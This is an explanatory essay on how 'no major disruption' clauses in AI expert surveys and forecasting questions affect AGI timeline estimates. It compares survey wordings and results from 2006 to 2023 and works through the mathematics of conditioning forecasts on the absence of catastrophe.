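# "No major disruption" assumptions in AI expert surveys and forecasting questions

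## What is a "no major disruption" assumption, and why does it matter for AGI dates?

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Their pooled answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For these predictions, AI Impacts asked them to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" (Grace, Sandkühler et al., *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

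Forecasters use a "no major disruption" assumption, or something close to it, to keep wars, pandemics, economic collapse and other upsets out of a forecast about technology. A survey instruction to make this assumption is a disruption clause. The resulting date is an estimate of when AGI would arrive if nothing big got in the way. It matches a forecast of when AGI will actually arrive only if upsets are very unlikely or would make little difference.

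The condition is short and easy to leave out. Grace and colleagues included it in their abstract: "If science continues undisrupted". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives the 2047 date in its summary without the condition. The report was published by RAND, a policy research organisation, and is aimed mainly at US policymakers. Someone who reads only the summary cannot tell that the date assumes no major disruption.

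### What a timeline forecast is

A timeline forecast gives the probability that an event will have happened by the end of each year. This *cumulative probability* can only rise or stay level over time. The year it reaches 50% is the *median*, the number usually quoted. In the 2023 survey, the pooled forecast gave a 10% chance of arrival by 2027, which is unlikely but plausible, and a 50% chance by 2047, so arrival after 2047 was as likely as arrival before it.

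The curve need not reach 100%. A forecaster who thinks a catastrophe might permanently prevent advanced AI will draw a curve that levels off below 100%, and if it levels off below 50%, it has no median. A forecaster who has the same opinions about AI but is told to disregard catastrophes will draw a higher curve with an earlier median.

Grace and colleagues built their curve by asking each respondent for three points. Half of the respondents gave years for fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%), and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The team then fitted a smooth curve through each person's three points and averaged the curves. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes the result of the previous round as the 50th percentile of an "equal mixture", meaning that every respondent's curve counted the same. The 2047 date is where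 the average curve crosses 50%, so it may not match any respondent's answer.

The surveys' forecast is also imprecise, even before accounting for wars. Respondents who gave years put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that readers should take the forecasts as "rough estimates".

A forecasting platform is a website where anyone can forecast the answer to a published question and receive a score once the answer is known. On Metaculus, one of the best known, forecasters enter a probability distribution over dates, and the site combines these into a single curve, the community prediction. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) is Metaculus' main question on AGI dates. In early 2025, when 1,499 people had forecast on it, the community's median was April 2030. The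 curve reached 25% in October 2026 and 75% in April 2038, with 1.7% of the probability beyond the end of 2199, where the question closes. By early December 2026, about 1,900 people had forecast, and Metaculus gave an estimate of 15 April 2030, eleven days later than before.

### HLMI and AGI

The survey asked about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which Grace and colleagues define as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." They told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption." The 2047 date therefore refers to when machines could do the work, and employers might take much longer to use them.

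*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, has no single definition. Sarma and colleagues use the term mainly for systems that match or outperform people at "most economically valuable work" in many different fields. "Most" is a weaker requirement than "every", so a system could meet this definition and still fall short of HLMI.

Metaculus uses a list of tests because a moderator has to be able to check the result. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, repeats the criteria. They require a single unified software system that can, among other things, reliably pass a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test, in which judges question the system by text, image and audio and try to make it fail. Sarma and colleagues consider the Metaculus bar lower than many common definitions of AGI, and they expect that tests narrow enough to check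 will tend to produce earlier dates.

The 2030 and 2047 forecasts are about different events and come from different people, and the survey's answers are three years older, so the 17-year gap can't be attributed to the disruption clause. To measure how a condition affects a forecast date, one has to keep the event and the forecasters the same and change only the condition.

### Derailments and accelerants

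A *derailment* is an event outside AI research that stops or delays the arrival of advanced AI. A Chinese invasion of Taiwan is the standard example, because so much of the world's advanced chip production is there. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an entry in an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, argued that an invasion would shut down most production of AI chips. The essay gave separate probabilities for derailment by war, regulation, pandemic and economic depression. That approach is useful, though the essay's overall estimate looks far too low from late 2026.

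That definition covers only causes "outside AI research." If larger models stopped getting better, AGI would also come later, but forecasts should account for that possibility because it reflects how hard AGI is to build. Sarma and colleagues' RAND analysis "largely assumes" that the current trajectory of investment, scaling and improvement will persist, and they list what could end it: a technical plateau, compute bottlenecks, tighter credit, public backlash or regulation. By the survey's definition, tighter credit, a backlash and new regulation could all be derailments, and a compute bottleneck might be one, depending on its cause, but a technical plateau is not. RAND's assumption therefore sets aside more than the survey's clause does, because researchers answering the survey were still supposed to allow for the chance that current methods would stop producing progress.

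An *accelerant* is an event outside the ordinary course of AI research that brings advanced AI sooner. One example would be a government crash programme, such as the "Manhattan Project-like" programme for AGI that a US congressional commission recommended in November 2024. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates what such a programme might achieve if the government pooled the private sector's computing power and spent about $244 billion a year, the same share of national income as the Apollo programme at its peak. By the end of 2027, the project could train a model with roughly 10,000 times the computation of GPT-4, about two years ahead of the trend. AGI would not necessarily arrive two years sooner, because, as Berg and Ho point out, very large training runs need smaller experiments first, and those take time.

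AI systems that speed up AI research are hard to classify. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists the automation of research among the most credible reasons for a departure from trend, alongside investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy. This automation could well bring AGI forward, but it is part of the course of AI research, so it does not count as an accelerant here, and a forecast should include it with or without a "no major disruption" assumption.

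A single event can also both speed up and slow down AI development. Berg and Ho note that a war over Taiwan might set off a national project. The war would give the government more reason to pursue one, but it would also make it harder for the chip designer Nvidia to supply the hardware. It is not obvious which effect would be larger. Forecasters on Metaculus also list a Taiwan war as a key factor, along with strong US regulation and a collapse in funding for AI companies.

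### Instruction, cancellation and silence

The survey includes an explicit instruction to leave out derailments. There is a decent case for this, since Grace and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers may lack "expertise in non-technical factors that influence the trajectory of AI." Someone who trains neural networks has no special insight into the risk of conflict in the Taiwan Strait, and the instruction lets them answer the part of the question they know about. But it is somewhat vague, because each respondent has to decide whether, say, a deep recession or an export ban on chips counts as "major". The word "negative" also makes the instruction one-sided, since it doesn't cover events that would speed up AI progress.

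A platform can get a similar result with a rule that cancels the question, so that nobody receives a score, if a catastrophe comes first. This is called *annulment*. Forecasters aren't told to ignore catastrophes, but their forecasts count only in futures where the question isn't cancelled, so those who care about their score have no reason to give weight to other futures. Human extinction would have the same effect without any rule, because there would be no one left to score.

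Many questions don't mention disruption. The 2023 survey, for example, included an instruction about disruption in its question about HLMI but not in its question about the *full automation of labour*, the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The pooled answers gave a 50% chance of full automation by 2116, which is 69 years later than for HLMI. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap, and the missing instruction is one of several possible explanations.

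When a question doesn't say whether to account for major disruptions, respondents don't reliably include them. A commenter on *Don’t Condition on no Catastrophes*, an essay about the wording of such questions, suggests that this is because people tend to have one mental model of AI progress and another, mostly separate, of nuclear war. Some leave war out because it never comes to mind, while others (the commenter calls them "pedants") adjust their answer for it. The average then mixes answers to two different questions, which is worse for readers than an explicit condition. Readers who know that a date excludes wars can try to adjust for them, but if the question didn't specify, they can't tell how much of the risk the date already includes.

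### A planner and a researcher

A government office may have to decide when to have retraining schemes and better unemployment insurance ready for workers whom AI displaces. Sarma and colleagues observe that such systems take years of legislative and administrative work, so the office cannot wait until the displacement is visible. It needs an *all-things-considered* forecast, which gives the probability that AGI arrives by a given year, taking into account everything that might delay or hasten it.

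The survey does not provide that number. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a one-in-five chance that some derailment delays HLMI until after 2047, and that the survey's even odds apply otherwise. The overall chance of HLMI by 2047 is then 40%, and the median falls some years after 2047. A crash programme would move the median earlier. If the office starts too late, workers go through the transition without protection, but starting too early ties up money and attention that present problems could have used.

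The "no major disruption" assumption matters for policies that depend on when AGI arrives. It matters less if planners follow the advice of Sarma and colleagues to prepare for a range of futures and hold specific dates loosely. For example, a team of experts who can evaluate AI systems is worth having whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2050, so a government can justify hiring them without adjusting the median forecast for the risk of war. Sarma and colleagues also give a Taiwan contingency as an example of something that governments must plan for even if they think it unlikely. A government that follows this advice may have one team preparing for a war over Taiwan while another works from an AGI date that assumes no such war.

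The researcher, by contrast, wants to know how hard AGI is to build, such as how much more computing power or how many new ideas it will take, and the risk of war only obscures that. Two engineers could agree on every technical point and still give all-things-considered dates decades apart because one is much more worried about nuclear war. They might argue about AI for a long time before noticing that they agree about it. *Don’t Condition on no Catastrophes* therefore recommends discussing forecasts with catastrophes set aside, which makes it easier to find where two people's models of AI differ. The essay adds that the usual phrase, "conditioned on" no catastrophe happening first, does not literally describe that forecast, even though most people answer as if it did.

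## Which surveys tell experts to assume no disruption, and in what words?

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, both then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), asked AI experts in 2012 and 2013 to "assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption." This is the best-known disruption clause, and AI Impacts has used the same wording since 2016.

Other surveys have used a different condition, or none. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) summarised the dates from the 19 surveys they knew of on the arrival of human-level AI. Most dates fell between 2035 and 2050, and in surveys from 2016 onwards most fell between 2040 and 2070. They note in a footnote that the surveys defined the event differently. The surveys also differed, less obviously, in what they told respondents to assume.

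### From "no global catastrophe" to "no major disruption"

In 2006 the organisers of AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College, asked participants when, at "the earliest", machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that of the 123 people who voted, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never". The question had no condition about catastrophes, so a vote for "never" could have come from someone who thought this was impossible or from someone who expected civilisation to collapse first, and the totals don't separate the two.

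In January 2011, FHI polled attendees at its Winter Intelligence conference. In *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) began their first question with "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress" and asked for the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, meaning a machine that could substitute for people in "virtually all cognitive tasks". Thirty-five people responded, and their median answers were 2028, 2050 and 2150. Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking the results "with a large grain of salt" because the group was small and self-selected.

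Read literally, the 2011 condition excludes only global catastrophes that *halt* progress. Forecasters would still need to account for a regional war, or a depression that cut research by half.

Alexander Kruel borrowed FHI's condition for a series of interviews about AI risk, which ran from 2011 to 2013, and then made it much broader. Gyrodiot (2020), in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, reproduces the last version, which starts "Assuming beneficial political and economic development and that no global catastrophe halts progress". Ten years of stagnation would satisfy FHI's condition but not this one, because Kruel's interviewees had to assume that things went well. In one interview where the question still had FHI's wording, Kruel added a note explaining the condition as no wars, no disasters and favourable political and economic development. The note goes well beyond the question's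 wording, which suggests that people can differ widely over what such a phrase covers.

Müller and Bostrom wrote the ten-word clause for their own survey. It excludes more disruptions than FHI's 2011 wording did, including ones that are not global or catastrophic and ones that would not stop science altogether. They nevertheless call the 2011 question "quite similar" to theirs, and they say they chose their questions to allow comparison with earlier polls. Respondents may well have taken both conditions to mean roughly "nothing terrible happens", in which case the difference in wording did little harm.

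Müller and Bostrom sent their survey to about 550 people in four groups, and 170 replied. They asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They called this "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), a term the AI Impacts surveys use for a harder target.

| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
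| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The dates are medians of the individual answers. Attendees of the general-intelligence conferences strongly influenced the overall 50% date of 2040. They gave 72 of the 170 replies and, as Müller and Bostrom note, are committed to the view that AI research should return to the goal of general intelligence. The median in each of the other three groups was 2048 or 2050.

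Respondents could tick "never" instead of choosing a year. Only seven did so for the 50% point, but 28, about one in six, did for the 90% point. Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of their averages. Respondents were supposed to assume that science would continue, so war or collapse should not have been their reason for ticking "never". Presumably they doubted that machines could ever do the job, or that anyone would want to build them.

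### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts kept the no-disruption clause but asked about a more demanding event. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, started from Müller and Bostrom's definition and replaced "most professions" with "every task". They also required machines to do the work "better and more cheaply" rather than only match a typical human. They point out that, other things being equal, earlier surveys should therefore give earlier dates. The 2016 survey's 50% date was 2061, 21 years later than Müller and Bostrom's 2040, but this difference is not evidence that experts had become less confident in the meantime.

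For that first survey, AI Impacts and its academic partners wrote to 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 responded. The paper's abstract reports the result, a 50% chance within 45 years, and omits the condition, but the survey question included it. Zhang and colleagues, who surveyed some of the same people again in 2019, reprint the 2016 wording with the condition in it.

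In the 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts put the clause directly above the HLMI question. It appears in both versions of the question, one asking for years and the other for probabilities (10, 20 and 40 years ahead), so everyone who answered about HLMI was shown it, though some may have skimmed it. The survey had 738 respondents, again from the two original conferences, and their pooled forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060. AI Impacts first reported this result as 36.6 years and described the figure as "conditional on" the clause.

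The 2023 survey, which produced the 2047 date, drew its 2,778 respondents from six conferences and journals instead of two. AI Impacts assigns questions at random to keep the survey short, so only some respondents saw the HLMI question, and 1,714 answered it.

The 50% date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. The definition and the clause stayed the same throughout, so a change of condition can't explain the shift. The larger pool of respondents doesn't seem to explain it either, since Grace and colleagues found that people from the four new venues held similar opinions to people from the original two. Researchers had changed their minds about AI, in a year that included the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

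AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024. In October 2025, Katja Grace wrote on the AI Impacts blog that the results were "coming soon" and that the team had kept the survey questions almost entirely the same every year.

### Surveys and questions without the clause

In the AI Impacts surveys, only the HLMI question includes the clause. It does not appear in the questions about the full automation of labour, single occupations such as truck driver and surgeon, or narrower tasks (39 in 2023) such as folding laundry and proving publishable theorems. The 2022 questionnaire opens with either the HLMI question or the occupation questions, depending on the respondent, and asks about tasks later. Some respondents had therefore read the clause a few minutes before they forecast the tasks, and others had never seen it. Those who had seen it may have kept it in mind, although the phrase "For the purposes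 of this question" implies that it applies only to the HLMI question.

For questions about what happens after HLMI, such as whether technological progress would speed up dramatically, AI Impacts used another assumption: "Assume that HLMI will exist at some point." This is much stronger in that it rules out every permanent obstacle, including the possibility that HLMI is beyond human ingenuity, but it allows any amount of delay.

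In 2019, Zhang and colleagues put the 2016 question, with the clause, to 49 people who had answered it three years earlier, and a new question without the clause to 289 others. The pooled 50% date was 2076 with the clause and 2060 without it. If anything, the clause should make the date earlier, so the difference probably comes from something else. Possible explanations are that the new question required machines to do only a little over 90% of economically relevant tasks, that the respondents were different people, and that 49 is a small sample.

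It is unclear what respondents to some surveys were supposed to assume. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) describes asking 200 AI researchers and 101 robotics researchers a question that "repeats" Müller and Bostrom's. His description includes the definition and the three probabilities but no disruption clause. The median 50% date was 2061 among the AI researchers and 2065 among the roboticists. Grace and colleagues cited these dates in 2017 as support for their own and called the two questions "almost identical". But Walsh used Müller and Bostrom's definition, which is easier to meet than Grace and colleagues', and his question may also have lacked the disruption clause.

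Walsh also recounts a 2016 survey by Oren Etzioni, who simply asked fellows of a leading AI society, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" A quarter of the 80 who replied chose "never". As with the Dartmouth vote, some of that quarter may have been thinking of catastrophes.

Future reviews will probably also include two surveys from 2026. In February, 59 people from a meeting of leaders in AI safety agreed to share their AGI forecasts. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel of scientists, industry leaders, economists and successful forecasters about timelines. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the highlights. A gap of several years between these forecasts and the 2047 date could come from differences in the people surveyed, the definition or the assumptions, so a fair comparison requires checking the full text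 of the questions first.

The table lists the surveys that gave a 50% date. Their organisers pooled the answers in different ways, which also affects the dates.

| Year | Survey | Condition | What machines must be able to do | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Sandberg and Bostrom | No global catastrophe halts progress | Virtually all cognitive tasks | 2050 |
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | Ten-word clause | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 |
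| 2016 | AI Impacts | Ten-word clause | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| 2017 | Walsh, AI researchers | None reported | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2061 |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues, new respondents | None | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid human | 2060 |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues, 2016 respondents | Ten-word clause | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2076 |
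| 2022 | AI Impacts | Ten-word clause | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2060 |
| 2023 | AI Impacts | Ten-word clause | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |

### What the ten words leave open

The 2022 questionnaire has no definition of a disruption and no examples next to the clause. Respondents had to interpret the clause themselves, and almost every word in it can be read in more than one way.

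*Human scientific activity* could mean all of science or just the part that matters for AI. If governments banned large AI training runs while physics and medicine flourished, one respondent might say that scientific activity was continuing and another that it had suffered a major disruption. It is also unclear how much of industry is included. Building a chip factory or a data centre is not science in the ordinary sense, but AI research depends on both. The word "human" is ambiguous too. Elsewhere in the same questionnaire, AI Impacts asked about a future in which AI systems do nearly all research and development. Human scientific activity might then dwindle while science as a whole sped up, and it would be odd to count that as the kind of disruption the clause is meant to rule out.

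*Continues* might mean that research goes on at all, that it stays at its present level, or that it keeps growing as it has in the past. A respondent who expects AI spending to level off in a few years without any crisis needs to know which meaning is intended. The forecast should account for the levelling-off under the first two readings, but arguably should ignore it under the third.

The clause also has no time limit, so it excludes more risk the longer the forecast period. Someone who gives a probability for ten years ahead has to assume ten years without a major disruption, while someone who gives a date for the 90% point may have to assume a century without one. Müller and Bostrom's respondents could pick any year up to 5000. In the 2011 poll, where the condition was that no global catastrophe halted progress, the latest answer for the 50% point was the year 3050, so that respondent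 assumed more than a thousand years without such a catastrophe. If the chance of a major disruption were 1% a year, for example, a ten-year forecast would leave out a risk of about 10%, and a forty-year forecast would leave out about 33%.

The word *major* implies a threshold but doesn't define it. AI Impacts asked some respondents how much less progress there would have been over the past decade with half the researchers, or with half the funding. Respondents could reasonably disagree about whether even a cut as large as a halving of funding in the next decade would be a major disruption. It is also unclear whether a disruption must be major for the world or for AI research. A pandemic could upend daily life around the world but hardly slow the work of an AI laboratory.

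*Negative* is also hard to interpret. The most natural reading is "negative for science". Respondents who read it that way would exclude an international agreement to pause AI development, but not a war that sped up research overall by leading governments to pour money into AI. Respondents who read it as "negative for the world" would exclude the war, and would keep the agreement in their forecasts if they thought, as its supporters would, that it was good for the world.

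Few respondents probably thought about any of this. AI Impacts told them in 2022 that the survey would take around 15 minutes, and most presumably took the clause as a request not to worry about disasters. Grace explains in the AI Impacts FAQ that the team tests its questions by having people talk through what they think each one means, which should catch gross misunderstandings. That may be good enough for someone who only wants a rough idea of what researchers think about AI. The vagueness becomes a problem when someone tries to add the missing risks back, because they have to know which risks each respondent left out. For example, some respondents might have excluded the risk of a funding crash while others had already included it in their answers.

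### Feasibility and choice

In the HLMI question, the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption" comes just before the disruption clause. It tells experts to ignore the time employers take to buy the machines, laws that might forbid their use, and customers who would rather deal with a person. The disruption clause alone would not have excluded these obstacles, because none of them is a disruption and all could persist in a peaceful and prosperous world.

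The instruction doesn't quite fit the rest of the question, which is about the probability of HLMI "existing". If companies know how to build a machine that could do every task but nobody has built one, HLMI is feasible but does not exist. The definition of full automation of labour is clearer, since it requires only that machines "could be built".

For the narrower tasks, AI Impacts went further and told respondents to disregard whether any lab would choose to build the system. A task counts as feasible if a leading lab would need less than a year to build the system "if they chose to". This excludes delays caused by restraint as well as by a lack of commercial interest. A system could count as feasible even if every lab refused to build it because it was too dangerous.

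However, the instruction covers only the last year of work. A system that is five years of research away will not become feasible if nobody does the research, so labs can still delay the date by losing interest early or agreeing to stop. A war that destroys the laboratories can also delay it, because then no lab could build the system even if it wanted to.

Forecasts of this kind are hard to check afterwards. In 2016 the survey's respondents gave a 50% chance that by about 2020 an AI system could play new levels of the video game Angry Birds better than the best human players. No system had done so when Zhang and colleagues published their paper in 2022. Academic teams with modest computing power had won the annual competition in most years, so perhaps the task was feasible and no large company had tried it. In that case, the forecast might have been correct even though no system had succeeded.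 The competition's organisers thought the problem was still too hard.

Zhang and colleagues avoided this in their survey by asking when a milestone would be "achieved and made public", which an outsider can verify. But respondents then have to predict what laboratories will want to do and what they will disclose, as well as what they will be able to do. For 13 of the 18 milestones that both surveys covered, the 2019 respondents gave earlier dates than the 2016 respondents had, even though the stricter wording should have led to later ones. Optimism about AI had evidently grown enough to outweigh the effect of the wording.

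### Why include the clause at all?

The main argument for the clause is based on the limits to researchers' expertise that Grace and colleagues acknowledge. Without it, each answer would mix a researcher's expert judgement about machine learning with an inexpert guess about the next world war, and nobody could separate the two. The clause lets readers combine the researchers' date with estimates of war or pandemic risk from people who study those things.

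A shared assumption also makes answers easier to compare, both between people and between surveys in different years. AI Impacts collected its 2022 answers in the summer after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when many people were worried about a larger war. If the question had included that risk, some of the 13-year shift by the autumn of 2023 might have reflected less worry about nuclear war. Because the question told respondents to assume no major disruption, it is more reasonable to read the shift as a change of opinion about AI.

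The clause also suits the curves that AI Impacts fits to people's answers. These are cumulative gamma distributions, which always climb to 100% eventually. Zhang and colleagues, who use the same type of curve, acknowledge that this is not strictly right, because some respondents think HLMI may never arrive. The curve would fit poorly for a respondent who expected a catastrophe to prevent HLMI. Telling people to assume no disruption removes one reason for a forecast to level off below 100%, but the curve still fits poorly for people who think HLMI is technically impossible.

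These are good reasons to include a condition, but not to leave it so vague. Answers are comparable only if respondents set aside roughly the same events. Giving two or three examples and stating whether bans and recessions count would have made that more likely. If AI Impacts changed the wording now, it would lose the exact match with its earlier surveys. It could mostly avoid this by giving the new wording to a random half of the respondents, as it already does with other variations in its questions.

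Even with the clause, researchers have to predict how much money investors will put into AI, how quickly computing will get cheaper and how many people will enter the field, excluding only changes drastic enough to count as a major disruption. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents judged that funding and cheaper computing had both contributed substantially to recent progress. Their HLMI dates therefore depend partly on economic forecasts, which are outside their main expertise.

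## Which probability does the condition ask for?

Respondents who agree on which events count as major disruptions could still exclude them in different ways. One forecaster could imagine a world where catastrophes can't happen but everything else is the same, and estimate when AGI would arrive there. This is a *catastrophe-removed* forecast. Another could keep their ordinary view of the future, discard every scenario in which a catastrophe comes before AGI, and estimate when AGI arrives in the remaining scenarios. This is a *no-catastrophe-first* forecast, and it is what "conditional on no catastrophe happening first" literally means.

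These can give dates decades apart, though they sound interchangeable. Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, showed this with an example in *Don’t Condition on no Catastrophes* (2018).

### Alice's three forecasts

Alice thinks that AGI, if nothing prevented it, would be equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 100 years. She thinks the same about a nuclear war that would cause human extinction. She treats the two dates as independent. Whichever event comes first prevents the other, and she considers no other catastrophe.

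Let *t* be the time from now in centuries. If war were impossible, the probability of AGI by time *t* would be *t*. This catastrophe-removed forecast has a median of 50 years.

Her all-things-considered forecast has to allow for war. AGI can arrive at time *s* only if war has not already happened, which has probability 1 − *s*. Integrating this from now to *t* gives the probability that AGI arrives by *t*, which is *t* − *t*²/2. This is 37.5% by year 50 and reaches 50% only at year 100, because war comes first in the other half of cases.

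For the no-catastrophe-first forecast, Alice keeps only the half of her futures in which AGI comes first, so she divides the last formula by one half and gets 2*t* − *t*². This equals one half when (1 − *t*)² = 1/2, which gives *t* = 1 − 1/√2 ≈ 0.293, so the median is about 29.3 years.

| Years from now | Catastrophe-removed | All-things-considered | No-catastrophe-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9.5% | 19% |
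| 25 | 25% | 21.9% | 43.8% |
| 50 | 50% | 37.5% | 75% |
| 75 | 75% | 46.9% | 93.8% |
| 100 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Median | 50 years | 100 years | 29.3 years |

Garrabrant mistakenly gives the last median as 33 years. The *mean* is 33.3 years, because the probability density is 2(1 − *t*) and the average of *t* under that density is 1/3. By year 33 the probability has passed 55%. The error doesn't weaken the argument, since the correct median is even further from 50.

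The literal condition favours early dates. Suppose Alice writes down 1,000 possible futures, with 100 AGI dates in each of ten decades. War comes first in about 5 of the 100 futures where AGI would have arrived in the first decade, and in about 95 of the 100 where it would have arrived in the last. After she crosses out the futures where war comes first, the decades have 95, 85, 75 and so on down to 5 left, or 500 in total. The first three decades contain 255 of these, so the median is shortly before year 30, compared with year 50 originally. The median moves earlier because she has kept only the futures in which AGI comes before war, not because she has learned anything about AI.

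### The general formulas

Alice's distributions make the arithmetic easy, but few people are certain that AGI would arrive within exactly a century. A common alternative is to assume a constant *hazard*, which is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. If the hazard is *a* for AGI and *c* for catastrophe, the two are independent, and *t* is now in years, the probabilities of AGI by time *t* are:

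- **Catastrophe-removed:** 1 − exp(−*at*)
- **All-things-considered:** *a*/(*a* + *c*) × (1 − exp(−(*a* + *c*)*t*))
- **No-catastrophe-first:** 1 − exp(−(*a* + *c*)*t*)

The term exp(−(*a* + *c*)*t*) is the probability that neither event has happened by time *t*, so 1 − exp(−(*a* + *c*)*t*) is the probability that at least one has. Whenever the first event happens, the probability that it is AGI is *a*/(*a* + *c*). Multiplying these last two probabilities gives the all-things-considered forecast. Dividing that forecast by *a*/(*a* + *c*) gives the no-catastrophe-first forecast.

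The last formula is also the probability that either AGI or a catastrophe has happened by time *t*. A forecaster who takes the condition literally therefore gives the date of whichever comes first and labels it an AGI date, as with Alice's 29.3 years.

The next table shows how the median changes with the risk of catastrophe. The hazards are made up for illustration, and the hazard for AGI is fixed at 2% a year.

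| Catastrophe hazard per year | Catastrophe-removed | All-things-considered | No-catastrophe-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 34.7 years | 35.4 years | 33.0 years |
| 0.5% | 34.7 years | 39.2 years | 27.7 years |
| 1% | 34.7 years | 46.2 years | 23.1 years |
| 2% | 34.7 years | Never reaches 50% | 17.3 years |

As the risk of catastrophe rises, the all-things-considered date gets later and the no-catastrophe-first date gets earlier. Someone who becomes more worried about nuclear war and follows the literal condition will therefore seem to expect faster AI progress than before.

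Over short periods, ignoring catastrophes distorts the estimate less than conditioning on their absence. With a 1% catastrophe hazard, the chance of AGI within five years is 9.5% if catastrophes can't happen and 9.3% all things considered. The two are close because a catastrophe has little time to occur first. The no-catastrophe-first probability is 13.9%, nearly 50% higher.

### Which one is the survey clause?

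The AI Impacts clause leaves unclear which probability respondents should give. AI Impacts asks them to "assume" that science continues without major disruption, and the most natural reading is that they should picture an undisrupted world and give a catastrophe-removed forecast. But AI Impacts described its 2022 result as "conditional on" the clause, and a conditional probability, taken literally, requires discarding the futures in which a major disruption occurs.

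A respondent asked about a fixed period, such as the next 50 years, could also rule out only catastrophes within that period. In Alice's model, there is a 37.5% chance that AGI comes first within 50 years, a 37.5% chance that war does, and a 25% chance that neither happens. Excluding the cases where war comes first leaves 62.5%, so the probability of AGI becomes 37.5/62.5, or 60%. Alice could therefore defend an answer of 50%, 60% or 75% to the same question without changing her mind about AI or war.

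Garrabrant wants her to say 50%. One commenter doubted that rewording the question would make much difference, since most respondents probably answer this way already.

### Resampling

It would be simple to ask Alice to imagine that war is impossible. But Garrabrant also looked for a procedure that starts from her all-things-considered beliefs, with war included, and recovers the 50 years. It works like this:

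1. Draw a future at random. If it ends with AGI, keep the date and stop.
2. If it ends with a catastrophe, note when. Then draw a new future, but only from those in which neither AGI nor any catastrophe has happened by that time.
3. If the new future also ends with a catastrophe, note the new, later time and draw again under the same rule. Continue until a future ends with AGI, and keep that date.
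4. Repeat the whole process many times. The dates form the new distribution, and its median is the answer.

Ordinary conditioning differs only in that the replacement can be any future. Suppose Alice draws a future in which war breaks out in year 60. Under ordinary conditioning, she might replace it with one in which AGI arrives in year 5. Resampling doesn't allow this, because the replacement must also be a future in which AGI had not arrived by year 60.

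The thousand futures show why this works. In the first decade, about 95 end with AGI, 95 end with war and 810 have neither. When Alice redraws the 95 that ended with war, about 5 of the replacements reach AGI before the decade is over. This brings the total to about 100, the tenth she would expect in a world without war. The same happens in every later decade, because each replacement starts where war ended the original future and has the same chance of AGI from then on. War therefore no longer affects the dates of AGI.

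Garrabrant had no good name for the procedure but compared it to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of predicting a sequence by considering every computer program that could have produced it. Some programs stop without producing another symbol, so the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to less than 100%. The usual fix is to scale them up to 100% at every step. Resampling likewise corrects for war as it goes along, while ordinary conditioning corrects only once, at the end.

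A shortcut is to weight each future by the inverse of the probability that no nuclear war happens before AGI arrives in it. AGI in year 80 has a 20% chance of not being pre-empted by war, so each future in which it arrives then should count five times. AGI in year 10 has a 90% chance, so those futures should count about 1.1 times. With these weights, Alice's AGI dates are evenly spread again and the median is 50 years. A commenter proposed this shortcut but used the inverse of the probability of war, which would favour early dates even more strongly than the literal condition does.

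Neither method can recover dates that never occur in the forecaster's model. If Alice were certain that war would come by year 60 unless AGI came first, none of her futures would have AGI in year 70. With no such futures to draw from or weight, researchers would have to ask her directly about a world without war.

### Why a worse setback can bring the date forward

Another commenter used the first human landing on another planet to illustrate a problem with leaving out catastrophes. Suppose you expect a landing in 50 years if all goes well, but think an economic disaster or a pandemic might delay it. The more severe you think that setback would be, the later your estimate. But once it is severe enough to count as a catastrophe, the condition excludes every future that contains it, and your estimate suddenly becomes much earlier.

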